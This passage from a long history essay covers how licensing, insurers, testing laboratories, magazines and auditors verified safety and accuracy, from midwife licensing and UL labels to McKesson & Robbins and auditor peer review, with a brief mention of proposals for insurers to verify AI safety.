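Childbirth is a better test of whether licensing saves lives. In the early twentieth century most American women gave birth at home, with either a doctor or a midwife in charge, so a death was easier to connect with one occupation. Midwives had also worked without any regulation before the licensing laws. Anderson and colleagues studied 1900 to 1940, when 22 states introduced licenses for midwives at different times. They had death records from before and after licensing for 18 of these states.

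They compared the change in maternal deaths after a state introduced licensing with the change over the same years in states whose rules had stayed the same. In its simplest form, their model is

ln(M) = state effect + year effect + b × L,

where M is the number of maternal deaths per 100,000 live births, and L is 1 when the state required licenses and 0 when it did not. The state effect removes lasting differences between states. The year effect removes changes that affected the whole country, such as the arrival of sulfa drugs in 1937. The estimate of b was −0.076, and since e to the power of −0.076 is about 0.927, licensing went with a fall of about 7.3%. Adding controls for the makeup of each state's population, its number of doctors, its other medical laws and the quality of its water and milk barely changed this. The average death rate was 648 per 100,000 births, so licensing prevented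 roughly 47 deaths for every 100,000 births.

Midwives attended only about 40% of births before the First World War. If the whole improvement occurred among their patients, and those patients had faced average risks before it, their death rate fell by about 18%.

General improvements in hygiene in the states that licensed midwives do not seem to explain the result. They should also have reduced deaths from tetanus and from infections unrelated to childbirth, but those deaths did not fall. Maternal deaths had not been falling faster in these states before the laws, and nothing suggested that doctors or midwives had begun to record them under other causes. The fall was largest in cities, where officials enforced the laws more strictly. A separate analysis of cities up to 1917 gave a similar figure of 6.7%, though with weaker statistical support once it allowed for each city's own trend.

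This is good evidence that licensing can protect patients, but it does not justify every barrier to entry. In some states a midwife needed only basic instruction from a nurse or health officer, and deaths still fell by about 5%. Anderson and colleagues could not show statistically that requiring examinations or midwifery school reduced deaths by more. They also could not separate the effect of the license itself from that of the training, rules on cleanliness and duty to call a doctor that came with it. The number of professional midwives did not fall, although nobody counted the untrained neighbors and relatives who also delivered babies. Anderson and colleagues consider it an open question whether licensing doctors saved lives.

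The history of childbirth is also evidence against the idea that patients trusted doctors because doctors got better results. By 1900 doctors attended about half of American births, and better-off women increasingly preferred them. Yet studies at the time found higher death rates among doctors' patients than among trained midwives' patients. Some of the difference may be because families called doctors to difficult births. But doctors also overused forceps and carried infections from their other patients, and many doctors blamed midwives for the resulting fevers. Women had a choice and chose doctors, which by O'Neill's test is real evidence of trust, but they seem to have trusted doctors more than the doctors' performance justified.

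### The closure of Black medical schools

Seven medical schools served Black students when Flexner made his inspections. He wanted to keep Howard, in Washington, and Meharry, in Nashville. *HBCUs and the Production of Doctors* quotes his judgment that the other five were "in no position to make any contribution of value" to the health of Black Americans. All five had closed by 1923.

Black students had few other places to study medicine. Historically Black schools trained nearly all the country's Black doctors before the 1960s, and in 1968 only 2% of American medical students were Black, according to *Projected Estimates of African American Medical Graduates* (Campbell, Corral and colleagues, 2020).

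Campbell and colleagues estimated how many doctors the five schools might have trained by 2019 if they had stayed open. They started from each school's average number of graduates, which ranged from about three to eleven a year, and assumed steady growth up to a limit of 100 graduates a year per school. Growth at the combined pace of Howard and Meharry, 0.9 extra graduates each year, gives a total of 27,773. The faster pace of Morehouse, a newer Black medical school in Atlanta, gives 35,315. In 2019 alone, the five schools would have added 355 Black graduates, raising the national number by 29%. If just the two schools still open after 1912 had survived, the totals would be 10,587 and 13,403.

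The estimate includes most of these doctors only because it assumes the schools would have grown. The five schools had produced only about 800 graduates in total. If they had continued at their average size, they would have trained about 3,100 more by 2019. Some of those students might have found places at Howard or Meharry instead.

The closures also had causes other than Flexner. Seven other Black medical schools had already closed between 1874 and 1908. The remaining schools were short of money, and their enrollment had been falling since 1906, partly because the Association of American Medical Colleges required entrants to have a four-year high school diploma. The requirement was meant to keep out badly prepared doctors, but it also excluded many Black students because segregated education had denied them a fair chance to earn the diploma.

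## Product testing paid for by insurers, manufacturers and buyers, 1855 to 2007

Testing a boiler is easier than judging a doctor. An engineer can fill a boiler with water at a higher pressure than it will hold in use, and another engineer can repeat the test a week later. State medical boards had no comparable test for doctors, so they judged diplomas and schools. But product tests cost money, and since the 1850s most of that money has come from insurers that would have to pay for an accident, manufacturers that wanted their products approved, or buyers who wanted advice.

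### Boiler insurers

Steam boilers powered British mills, and they sometimes exploded. In November 1853 the engineer William Fairbairn gave evidence about a burst boiler that had killed seven people at a mill in Blackburn. According to Grace's Guide, he traced the explosion to the boiler's defective condition and asked that his fee go to the victims' families. Fairbairn proposed an inspection service to find such defects before boilers burst, and in 1854 the Manchester Steam Users' Association was formed, apparently the first boiler inspection authority in Britain (Science Museum Group's *Manchester Steam Users Association*). It soon enrolled 271 steam users, whose subscriptions paid for engineers to examine their boilers.

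The association later backed its inspections with a guarantee. Its first chief engineer, Robert Longridge, left in 1858 and spent the next two decades reporting on boilers for a commercial insurer, the Steam Boiler Assurance Company. In the United States, the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi in 1865, killing more than a thousand people. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company began selling inspection and insurance together the next year.

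An insurer has a simple reason to inspect carefully. Suppose an inspection costs c and lowers the yearly chance of an explosion from p to q, and an explosion would cost the insurer L. The inspection pays for itself when

(p − q) × L > c.

If a policy covers £1,000 and an inspection cuts the annual risk from 1 in 200 to 1 in 1,000, the insurer saves an average of £4 a year. It should be willing to pay £2 for that inspection, but nothing for one that finds no faults. A boiler insurer had to pay for an explosion however careful its inspector had been, whereas the judges in the Kingston Cotton Mill case excused auditors who had taken reasonable care.

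But L includes only what the insurer has to pay. If a policy covered the boiler and the building but not the stoker, the insurer had no financial reason to protect the stoker beyond protecting the boiler and the building. Still, an explosion that killed the stoker usually wrecked the boiler too, so the insurer had a reason to prevent it. Inspection was voluntary, and explosions killed 617 people and injured 997 between 1864 and 1874. These totals don't separate inspected boilers from others, so they can't be used to judge how well the inspectors worked.

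An explosion also left wreckage for engineers to study. Longridge's reports described the defects he often found and the likely causes of particular explosions, and some included pictures of the mangled boilers (Elton Engineering Books). Inspectors could learn from one another's failures in a way auditors could not, because a successful accounting fraud leaves nothing to examine.

### Underwriters Laboratories and its label

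Fire insurers faced a similar problem with electricity in the 1890s. The Chicago World's Fair of 1893 had miles of new wiring beneath buildings of plaster and jute, and insurers considered refusing to cover the fair. They brought in William Merrill, a young electrical engineer from Boston, to inspect the wiring. The next year he opened a laboratory above a fire patrol station in Chicago, with two employees, $350 of equipment and modest support from two regional insurers' organizations (UL Research Institutes' *Our History*). The laboratory became Underwriters Laboratories, or UL.

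In March 1894, Merrill ran his first official test, on asbestos paper that its maker sold as fireproof insulation. He found that it was fireproof but did not insulate. In 1895 his staff completed 75 tests on a budget of $3,000, about $40 each. These details come from *Engineering Progress* (2016), Underwriters Laboratories' authorized history, which is full of praise for the organization but gives a useful account of its methods.

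Testing a sample reveals little about the thousands of copies that a factory makes afterwards. A manufacturer could send in a carefully built lamp and then sell a cheaper one. UL's label service, which began in 1906, addressed this problem. Laboratory engineers first tested samples under harsh conditions to find out when they failed. A council of outside experts, many of them insurance underwriters, then reviewed the findings. If the product passed, a local inspector had to examine the first batch, using a handbook written for that product, before the manufacturer could attach labels. The inspector also returned to the factory regularly.

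By 1916 a UL test took a month on average, and the manufacturer paid whether or not the product passed. About half of products passed, which is decent evidence that UL was not simply selling approval. The share that eventually passed was presumably higher, because manufacturers could make changes and apply again. UL declined to consult on redesigning products that failed, a role that would have given it a stake in the new design.

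UL issued about 50 million labels a year in 1915 and 50 million a month by 1923. In 1977 its inspectors made 254,000 unannounced factory visits.

After a review in the late 1960s, UL went from one factory visit a year to four, which made a large difference. Suppose a factory uses bad wire for one month of the year, and any inspector who visits that month will notice. One visit at a random time has a 1 in 12 chance of catching the problem, or about 8%. With four visits at independent random times, the chance is 1 − (11/12)⁴, or about 29%.

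### Why UL stayed credible when manufacturers paid

In 1917 UL separated its finances from the National Board of Fire Underwriters, the insurers' organization that had helped to fund it, and relied on manufacturers' fees. Much like a company auditor, it was now paid by the companies whose work it checked. Yet its label became more widely used.

Manufacturers were already paying for tests before the change in 1917, and Merrill had complained that the National Board's press notices exaggerated what it contributed. Insurers kept their influence after the change. They continued to sit on the councils that reviewed test results, and Alphonso Dugan, a manager at the Hartford Fire Insurance Company, chaired UL's board from 1921 to 1938. UL did not widen its membership beyond the insurance industry until 1968. For about fifty years, then, manufacturers paid for the tests, but people whose companies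 would have to pay for fires helped oversee the testing, a kind of oversight that company auditors did not have.

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) gives a different explanation. A product's buyers are usually the people it might hurt, so they want it to be safe, and manufacturers therefore want a rigorous test to show them that it is. This is plausible, but people who observed the trade in the 1960s did not describe shoppers that way. Arnold Elkind, who had spent two years investigating household products, told Congress in 1970 that manufacturers took for granted that safety did not sell.

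Demand from professionals probably mattered more than demand from shoppers. Sears, which sold thousands of UL-certified products, had a reputation to lose and could compare one supplier with another. Local electrical inspectors and insurers also relied on the UL label, and in the 1950s European manufacturers had trouble selling in the United States without it. Someone buying a lamp benefited without having to know what UL had tested.

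UL also had many clients and, for most of the century, little competition. In 2000 it certified products for 61,869 manufacturers, so under the simple 1/n formula based on DeAngelo's argument, it would have profited from hiding a problem only if the chance of exposure was below about 0.0016%. The formula overstates UL's incentive to hide problems, because a manufacturer who disliked an honest verdict had few other certifiers to choose from.

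The lack of competition had drawbacks. UL admits in its own history that by the 1970s some of its staff had become insular and averse to customer service. Rival laboratories complained that federal rules protected UL's position.

### The 1970 commission on product safety

In 1967 Congress set up a National Commission on Product Safety, chaired by Elkind, to find out whether industry was protecting consumers well enough on its own. According to *Governing Safety*, the commission held 22 days of hearings, at which UL and several trade associations defended voluntary testing and the commissioners doubted that it was adequate. In its report, the commission estimated that accidents involving household products injured 20 million Americans a year and killed 30,000.

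The commission's findings, in the Senate Committee on Commerce's *National Commission on Product Safety* (1970), were fairly favorable to laboratories. The commission called the protection they gave consumers "substantial", but "theoretically flawed" because even nonprofit laboratories depended on manufacturers' goodwill. This was a milder criticism than accusing laboratories of passing dangerous products to please their clients. The commission was harsher about seals of approval that trade associations awarded to their own industries, or that magazines gave in return for advertising. Buyers might think that an independent party had checked the product, and they tended to read more into a seal than it meant, which is another example of the expectation gap.

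It also criticized how industries wrote safety standards. Most industries wrote them by consensus, so the least responsible manufacturers could keep the others from adopting stricter ones. So even an honest laboratory might test a product against a standard that was too weak.

The commission wanted a federal agency that could set mandatory standards, accredit private laboratories and require independent tests of products that might be dangerous. It rejected government testing of every product as unnecessary and far too expensive. When a senator asked who would pay the laboratories, Elkind said manufacturers would. The proposal therefore kept the financial arrangement the commission had called flawed, but added a public body to check the laboratories. The committee's chairman, Warren Magnuson, pointed out that regulators sometimes became captives of the industries they regulated. Elkind hoped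 to prevent this by giving the agency an official whose only job was to argue for consumers.

UL had started to reform before the report came out. In 1968 it opened its membership to consumer representatives, government bodies and safety experts, and limited any single interest to a third of the seats on its board. It also set up a consumer council. The threat of regulation evidently helped, as it had with British railway audits in 1849.

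Congress created the Consumer Product Safety Commission in 1972. One of its early projects was a mandatory standard for television sets. The 1970 report had listed some models as unreasonably hazardous. The commission accepted UL's offer to draft the standard. After its engineers had spent 7,000 hours on the project, UL concluded that no mandatory standard was needed. UL may have been right about televisions, but voluntary standards were its business, and it had spent a decade defending them.

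### Rival laboratories

By the late 1970s at least 100 American organizations certified products, according to the National Bureau of Standards, but federal workplace rules favored two of them. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) required employers to use approved equipment in many situations, and its rules named two laboratories with roots in insurance, UL and Factory Mutual, whose approval was acceptable. Other laboratories could qualify in principle, but OSHA had no working procedure for recognizing them.

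Leonard Frier, who ran a small Baltimore laboratory called MET, applied in 1974. *Lenny and Goliath* (1995), a Compliance Engineering article sympathetic to Frier, describes what followed. MET sued OSHA in 1982, and the agency agreed to change its rules by March 1984 but missed the deadline. MET sued again in 1987, and a judge ordered OSHA to finish within 120 days. By then the agency had admitted that it might have created a "duopoly".

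The final rule, of April 1988, removed the names of UL and Factory Mutual from 23 provisions and replaced them with the term "nationally recognized testing laboratory". A laboratory now had to show OSHA that it could carry out the tests, inspect factories, remain independent of manufacturers and handle appeals. UL did not object. Its representative had told a hearing, in testimony that OSHA quoted in the rule, "We don't want to be singled out, named." UL and Factory Mutual still received five years of temporary recognition without having to meet the new conditions (OSHA, 1995). When OSHA extended this period, MET sued a third time.

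By 1995 more than ten laboratories had federal recognition. Prices had fallen and manufacturers waited less time for results, although UL still had at least 80% of the market for certifying electrical appliances. It is harder to say whether the tests remained as strict, because manufacturers notice delays and high prices at once, while leniency is hard for anyone to notice. UL had begun allowing some clients to do part of the testing themselves, and an OSHA auditor thought that these programs might break the new rules. OSHA then issued a more generous interpretation of the rules. Nobody had shown that the programs endangered anyone.

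Competition among testing laboratories was probably safer than competition among company auditors because the laboratories mostly tested against the same published standards, many of which UL had written. If a laboratory passed a bad switch, a rival could test the same switch and show that it failed. Shared standards don't guarantee reliable certification, though. Certifiers paid by food companies and medical device makers have missed serious dangers.

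A trusted label also attracts forgers. In 1997 American customs officers seized more than two million products with counterfeit UL marks. In May 2026 the Consumer Product Safety Commission announced a national crackdown on fake safety labels, many of them on imported goods sold online (CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Launches Crackdown on Fake Safety Labels* (2026)).

### The Good Housekeeping seal

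*Good Housekeeping*, an American magazine, ran its own testing institute and introduced a seal of approval in 1909. It also sold advertising to the companies whose products it approved. If it rejected a product, it could lose an advertising account worth much more than the fees a testing laboratory would risk losing.

In 1939 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, brought a case against Hearst Magazines, the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*. The commission objected to exaggerated claims in the magazine's advertisements, and to seals and guarantees that suggested more thorough testing than the magazine had done. In 1941 it ordered Hearst to stop. *Good Housekeeping* gave up the words "Tested and Approved" and promised instead to replace or refund products that were defective or not as advertised.

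The new promise was more honest. Like the guarantees on Akerlof's list, it did not require readers to believe anything about the magazine's laboratory. But it gave the publisher only a weak reason to test carefully. The magazine had promised the buyer of a $5 iron only $5, even if the iron burned down a house. Suppose a company spent $20,000 advertising that iron in the magazine, 10,000 readers bought one, and 2% of them asked for their money back. The refunds would cost $1,000.

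In 1969 a California appeals court let a woman who had slipped in a pair of new shoes sue Hearst for negligence, because she had relied on the *Good Housekeeping* seal when she bought them. But magazines could still choose which products to consider. *Good Housekeeping* and *Parents* tested and labeled only brands that advertised in their pages, according to a 1971 newspaper article quoted in UL's history. A reader who saw an iron without a seal could not tell whether it had failed a test or its maker had not bought an advertisement.

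### A safety code used against a competitor

Manufacturers have also influenced safety bodies by supplying the experts. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a safety code for boilers, which most American states had written into law by the 1970s. Volunteers wrote and interpreted the code, and many of them worked for companies it affected.

One provision concerned a device that shuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In the 1960s a small company, Hydrolevel, began selling one that waited briefly before shutting off the fuel, and in 1971 it won over one of McDonnell & Miller's important customers.

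John James, a McDonnell & Miller vice president, was vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee responsible for this part of the code. He and colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, and they planned a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code. ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin, who drafted a reply suggesting that such a device might not be safe. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then used the reply to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product violated the code.

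Hydrolevel sued under the antitrust laws. McDonnell & Miller settled, as did Hardin's employer, but ASME fought the case to the Supreme Court, arguing that it had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it. In 1982 the court ruled against it by six votes to three. Customers had believed the letter because it came from ASME, which had given the men their authority. Making the society pay would give it a reason to supervise its volunteers.

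Hardin worked for the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. A boiler insurer should have wanted whichever device was safest, and this is the strongest argument for giving insurers a say over safety. But an employee's interests can differ from the company's. A misleading answer to one technical question did the harm without anyone having to corrupt a test, and customers had no good way to see who had written the answer.

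### Tests that buyers paid for

Consumers Union began in 1936, after a strike at an older product-testing organization, Consumers' Research. Subscribers paid for the tests, and its magazine, now called *Consumer Reports*, accepted no advertising. Its staff bought products from ordinary shops without saying whom they worked for, and the organization forbade manufacturers to quote its ratings in advertisements.

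This avoided the conflict of interest that *Good Housekeeping* had, because no manufacturer was a customer that could threaten to withdraw its business. Anonymous shopping also ensured that Consumers Union tested products readers might actually buy. Some advertisers and publishers criticized Consumers Union, and many newspapers refused to carry advertisements for its magazine.

Testing a few units bought at retail works well for finding a bad design, which every unit shares, but poorly for finding occasional bad workmanship, a limitation that UL's factory visits do not have. If 5% of a company's heaters are defective, the chance that at least one of three purchased heaters has the defect is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Retail testing also comes too late for anyone who has already bought the product. A subscriber can lend the magazine to neighbors who pay nothing, so readers as a group probably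 spend less on testing than it is worth to them.

Independence did not prevent mistakes. In January 2007 *Consumer Reports* announced that most of the 12 infant car seats it had tested had failed, some disastrously. It said an outside laboratory had simulated side crashes at 38 miles per hour. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal agency for road safety, examined the data and found the tests had simulated crashes at more than 70 miles per hour. When the agency tested the same seats at the speed *Consumer Reports* had intended, they stayed in their bases.

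Some simple physics shows how a test can be wrong by a factor of about two. Suppose a moving car strikes the side of a stationary car of the same mass, and the two move off together. Momentum is the same before and after the crash, so

m × v = 2m × u, and therefore u = v/2.

The car that is hit reaches only half the speed of the car that hits it, so a laboratory that suddenly accelerates a child seat to 38 miles per hour has simulated being hit by a car travelling at about 76.

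*Consumer Reports* withdrew the article two weeks after publishing it, told its readers why, and asked outside experts to find out what had gone wrong. In DeAngelo's terms, the magazine had been willing to report problems but had failed at the earlier step of finding real ones. Parents had read that their car seats were dangerous, and some may have trusted the seats less or replaced them unnecessarily.

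The retraction was quick partly because the mistake was easy to prove. The agency had equipment to repeat the tests, the seats were on sale everywhere, and it was easy to see whether a seat had stayed in its base. *Consumer Reports* also had less to lose by admitting the error than an auditor would. Subscribers wanted correct ratings, and no client would sue over having relied on a favorable report. Openly admitting the mistake is some evidence of honesty, but an outside body still had to discover it.

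### Crash tests

American car insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in 1959, and in 1995 it began publishing ratings from its own frontal crash tests. Weil argues that insurers want the ratings to be accurate because they pay for the injuries and damage that drivers cause. The institute can also rate how well a car protects people who did not choose it, such as pedestrians. A buyer may care little about pedestrians' safety, but the driver's insurer may have to pay a pedestrian who is injured.

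Joint funding also meant that no insurer had to pay alone for crash tests that would help its rivals, since every insurer can use a rating once it is public.

In Europe the initiative came from governments, together with motoring clubs and consumer groups. The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) published its first results, for seven small cars, in February 1997. Its frontal test crashed each car into a barrier covering 40% of the car's width at 64 kilometers per hour, compared with 56 kilometers per hour in the legal test Europe was then introducing. Because energy rises with the square of speed, Euro NCAP's crash involved about 31% more energy.

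None of the seven cars earned more than three stars out of four for protecting its occupants, and the Rover 100 earned only one. Volvo's S40 earned four in July, although manufacturers had protested that the tests were so severe that no car ever could. Once one manufacturer had done it, the others had a strong reason to catch up. In 2001 the Renault Laguna became the first car to earn five stars, under an extended scale.

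Buyers could understand a star rating without knowing any engineering, and they could see photographs of the crushed Rover, which soon went out of production. Flexner had found something similar when he published the incomes of medical schools, but a crashed car relates much more directly to what buyers care about than a school's budget does to what patients care about.

Manufacturers may also design for the test instead of for real crashes. In 2012 the IIHS added a frontal crash test in which the barrier struck only a quarter of the car's width, on the driver's side. Many expensive cars that had done well in the older test did badly. Manufacturers strengthened their cars, and ratings improved. The institute then ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had earned its top rating on the driver's side. Only one earned the top rating on both sides, because some manufacturers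 had reinforced only the side that the institute tested.

The ratings were still useful. Drivers were better protected than before, and the institute started rating the passenger's side too. But a published test gradually becomes less informative as manufacturers learn what it contains, so testers have to keep changing it.

### What the trusted testers had in common

How a tester was paid mattered, but it did not determine whether people could rely on the results. UL did well while manufacturers paid for its work. Consumers Union made a serious mistake even though it took no money from manufacturers, and an insurance company's employee helped to mislead Hydrolevel's customers. Three other conditions recur in the cases that went well.

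Other people could repeat the tests. The road safety agency caught the error in the car-seat ratings by doing so, and any recognized laboratory could check another's work on a switch the same way. The Hydrolevel letter gave an opinion, which nobody could check by repeating a test.

Failures were also visible, and people could trace them to a cause. Investigators soon examined a burst boiler or a burned-out house. Asbestos is the clearest exception. UL's early tests helped to make it popular in schools and houses, and they correctly showed that it resists fire. But asbestos also causes fatal diseases, often decades after people breathe in the fibers. A fire test could never have revealed that danger, and outsiders could not see it for many years.

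Finally, somebody who relied on the result stood to lose if it was wrong and had the power to demand a better one. Insurers are the best example, because they pay for accidents and can refuse to cover anything untested. Car buyers are another. A bystander bears the loss but has no such power, which is one reason Weil wants insurers to verify the safety of AI. Shareholders stand to lose from a bad audit and can, in theory, dismiss the auditor. But they cannot repeat the audit, and they may not learn that it was bad until the company has collapsed.

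## American company auditors from 1931 to the fall of Arthur Andersen

In the United States, as in Victorian Britain, most large companies hired outside auditors before any general law required it. By 1933 about 85% of the companies on the New York Stock Exchange had independent audits, according to *The Securities Acts and Independent Auditors* (Wiesen, 1978). The exchange had pressed for this, and from April 1932 it asked every company applying for a listing to promise annual audits.

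An outsider who relied on a careless audit could do little about it. The leading case was *Ultramares Corporation v. Touche*, which New York's highest court decided in 1931. Accountants at Touche, Niven & Company had certified the balance sheet of Fred Stern & Company, a rubber importer, and supplied 32 signed copies, knowing that Stern would show them to lenders. The balance sheet showed a net worth of more than $1 million, but the company was insolvent. Ultramares made loans to Stern based on the balance sheet and lost money when Stern failed.

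Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo ruled that Ultramares could not recover its losses for carelessness, because it had no contract with the auditors. He reasoned that otherwise a single oversight could expose auditors to claims "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class." Outsiders could still sue for fraud, which included certifying accounts without a genuine belief in them. The judges in the Kingston Cotton Mill case had already limited how much care an auditor owed. Cardozo's ruling left the client as the party best placed to sue over a careless audit, and in the worst cases the client had supplied the false figures.

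### The Securities Acts

After the crash of 1929, Congress set out to make companies tell investors the truth about their finances. Three lawyers drafted much of the Securities Act of 1933 over a weekend in April, basing it on the English Companies Act. Early drafts required an audit only if a company's filing looked doubtful, according to the SEC Historical Society's *The Richard C. Adkerson Gallery on the SEC Role in Accounting Standards*. The Senate committee also considered having government employees do the audits.

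Colonel Arthur Carter, president of the New York State Society of Certified Public Accountants, testified against that idea. The Journal of Accountancy's *Accountancy in America* dates his testimony to April 1. Senator Alben Barkley asked whether Carter's members had any connection with the controllers who kept companies' accounts. Carter said they had none and that his members audited the controllers. "Who audits you?" Barkley asked. "Our conscience," Carter said. Barkley did not pursue the point and asked instead whether a controller was much the same as an auditor. Carter replied that a controller took orders from superiors and so was not independent.

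As Carter had wanted, the 1933 Act required independent accountants to certify the financial statements of companies offering new securities to the public. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and let it require audits of listed companies' annual reports. Congress did not employ or license auditors.

This greatly benefited the profession, but it is weak evidence that auditors had earned the senators' trust. Wiesen found that the committee knew little about auditing and had little patience for it. Members asked Carter the same questions more than once, and the chairman hurried him along. Robert Healy, chief counsel of the agency that would first administer the 1933 Act, told the senators that he did not know what auditors did. Four years later, as an SEC commissioner, he recalled that it had been hard even to find a definition of "audit".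 Private accountants did have practical advantages. Carter could point to about 15,000 who were already available, and companies would pay for their work.

Congress also gave investors who bought newly issued securities the right to sue the accountants for negligence if the certified statements were false. Wiesen quotes a 1933 article, co-written by the future Supreme Court justice William O. Douglas, which said that the Act gave these buyers the protection that Ultramares, a lender, had sought from the New York court and been denied.

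The SEC then stopped auditors from bargaining this liability away. In 1941 its chief accountant, William Werntz, ruled that a company's auditors were not independent because the company had promised to cover any damages they might owe, except for willful misstatements. The promise removed or greatly weakened a major reason to be thorough. The SEC's *Accounting Series Releases* (1968) includes his opinion, along with earlier rulings against auditors who owned a substantial stake in a client or worked as its financial officer. According to one ruling, the aim was to prevent "impalpable and unprovable biases" as well as deliberate lies, which is close to what later writers called capture. But the rules did not treat the audit fee as a threat to independence.

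### McKesson & Robbins

The first major test of the new system was a fraud at McKesson & Robbins, a drug company with reported assets of $87 million. Its president and largest shareholder, who called himself Dr. F. Donald Coster, was really Philip Musica, a swindler with earlier convictions who had bought the company with profits from bootlegging (Clikeman, in *McKesson & Robbins*). Two of his brothers held senior jobs there under false names, and a third helped from outside.

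In March 1939 the American Institute of Accountants (1939) sent its members a confidential summary of the testimony. The company's balance sheet for the end of 1937 included about $10 million of nonexistent inventory and $9 million of fictitious receivables, which together made up more than a fifth of its reported assets.

All the invented items belonged to the trade in crude drugs, the raw materials for medicines. The conspirators ran seven dummy firms to fake this trade. On paper, McKesson bought the drugs from five of them, Canadian suppliers that stored the drugs until McKesson found a buyer. The sixth, an agency called W. W. Smith & Company, then supposedly sold them to customers abroad. The customers supposedly paid the seventh, a private Canadian finance house called Manning & Company, which used the money to pay the suppliers. According to Time's *Drug Mystery*, the crude drug department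 reported a profit each year, and the company added it to the stock and the debts owed to it on its books. The profit never turned into cash, as some of it eventually would have in a real business.

The auditors, Price Waterhouse, spent 21,000 hours on the 1937 audit, about ten years' work for one person. They compared the prices of the drugs with invoices and trade journals, sales with shipping papers, and payments with statements from Manning. The suppliers' letters confirming how much stock they held came by post directly to the auditors' offices. But the conspirators had forged all of these documents, so the checks showed only that the forgeries were consistent with one another.

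The auditors had not looked at the drugs or written to the customers. Baxter (1999), in *McKesson & Robbins*, traces both omissions to an agreement Price Waterhouse made when it accepted the audit in 1924. The auditors testified that they had later asked about writing to customers, and that Coster had asked them not to. The auditors thought it unnecessary because the foreign accounts seemed in excellent condition, with customers apparently paying promptly and no bad debts in the records. W. W. Smith had also guaranteed the debts, but only up to $900,000, a tenth of the invented amount.

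The company's treasurer, Julian Thompson, did the most to uncover the fraud. The stock exchange suspended trading in the shares in December 1938, and Coster killed himself soon afterwards. Price Waterhouse later refunded about $500,000 in fees.

Price Waterhouse could say that it had followed accepted practice. The SEC found that accountants generally recommended inspecting stock and writing to debtors, and often did both, but that the profession required neither. As in the Kingston Cotton Mill case, the auditors had trusted a manager who gave them no obvious reason for suspicion. McKesson's directors testified that they had never doubted Coster's integrity.

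### A better method

The profession acted quickly. In May 1939 the council of the American Institute of Accountants recommended new procedures, and members approved a revised version in September. The institute's *Statements on auditing procedure, no. 1-24* (1948) reprints the text. Under the revised procedures, where stock was an important item, auditors should attend the stock-taking "wherever practicable and reasonable" and could have items counted in front of them. Where debts owed to the company were important, auditors should write directly to debtors and decide for themselves how many to contact. If an outside warehouse held a significant share of a company's assets, its written confirmation was no longer enough, and auditors had to make further inquiries.

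These steps would have made the McKesson fraud much harder. Until 1935 the imaginary drugs were supposed to be in Bridgeport, Connecticut, where the auditors could have gone to look for them. After that they were supposed to be in Canada, where the new rule about warehouses would have covered them. Writing to customers to confirm their debts was less certain to work, because people who could forge letters from suppliers could also forge replies from customers. But they would have had to succeed every time. Suppose the auditors had written to 20 customers, and the conspirators had a 95% chance of intercepting each letter and forging a convincing reply. Their chance of succeeding with all 20 would have been 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

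The institute was less willing to change what it promised. In its statement, it insisted that an auditor was "in no sense" an insurer or guarantor, and that auditors could still rely on a client's honesty unless something aroused suspicion. It said the old methods were sufficient, with very few exceptions. It also dropped a recommendation that auditors always tell readers when they had left out one of the new procedures, because it thought such notes cast unwarranted doubt on sound accounts. The SEC disagreed, and from March 1941 its rules required auditors to name any normal procedure they had omitted for an important item and explain why.

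Within a year, war production made the new duty hard to carry out, because some factories could not stop for a stock-taking without delaying deliveries. The SEC kept the duty but let those factories' auditors skip it only if they used other checks and disclosed the omission and the reason in their certificate, according to wartime releases collected by the SEC (1956).

McKesson is the best example in the history of auditing of a failure that improved the method. The fraud had a clear physical cause: nobody had gone to see whether the drugs were there. The remedy was specific, and anyone reviewing an auditor's files could later see whether the auditor had applied it. Auditors also had good reason to improve because it was embarrassing for clients to pay somebody else to check the same figures. Time reported that after the scandal the directors of Schenley, a whiskey company, hired consulting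 engineers to prove that its $44 million of stock existed.

### Consulting, Congress and peer review

Better procedures help auditors find problems but don't make them report what they find. This became a larger concern as the big firms sold their clients more tax advice, computer systems and management consulting. As early as 1942, the SEC said it would consider all the services an accountant performed for a company when judging the accountant's independence. It did not forbid the other services, though. According to its later figures, consulting and similar work grew from 13% of the largest firms' revenue in 1981 to about half in 1999.

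Criticism from Congress came first, in the 1970s. The Penn Central railroad had collapsed in 1970, in what was then the largest American bankruptcy, and the SEC scolded its auditors for failing to exercise "critical and independent judgment". A Senate subcommittee under Lee Metcalf concluded that the profession was not independent enough and could not regulate itself. According to PCAOB's *In the Arena*, a speech by a member of the federal board that has overseen auditors since 2002, the subcommittee's report proposed an outside body that would set auditing standards, review firms' work and publish the faults it found. Within the profession, John Biegler, the head of Price Waterhouse, wanted audit firms to register with the SEC, publish their financial results and submit to regular reviews. Other accountants resisted, and Congress adopted none of these proposals.

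The profession had meanwhile set up its own inquiry, the Commission on Auditors' Responsibilities, in October 1974. It found that many people who used financial statements thought the auditor had written them, when the company's managers had. The expectation gap evidently remained after forty years of compulsory audits.

The accountants offered peer review instead of an outside regulator. From 1977, firms that audited public companies and joined a new section of the profession's national institute had to let another firm examine their work every three years. The reviewers read the firm's quality-control procedures and the files of a sample of audits, then published an opinion. A Public Oversight Board, made up mostly of eminent people from outside the profession, oversaw the system. Firms' membership dues funded the board, which could not punish anyone.

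Peer review had an advantage over relying on auditors' consciences, because the reviewers were experts who could read confidential files. It probably caught sloppy procedures but was much less likely to expose one corrupted audit at a large firm. Suppose a firm has ten badly compromised audits, and reviewers look at one audit in 20. Their chance of opening the file of at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and they would still have to recognize the problem and report it. Reviewers also left out audits that were the subject of lawsuits, where serious failures were most likely.

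The reviewing firms also had poor incentives. There were only eight very large firms in 1977 and five by 1998, so a firm that gave a rival a harsh report could expect that rival, or a similar firm, to review its own work before long. None of the largest firms ever failed a review. They may all have been competent, or they may have been lenient with each other, and an outsider could not tell which.

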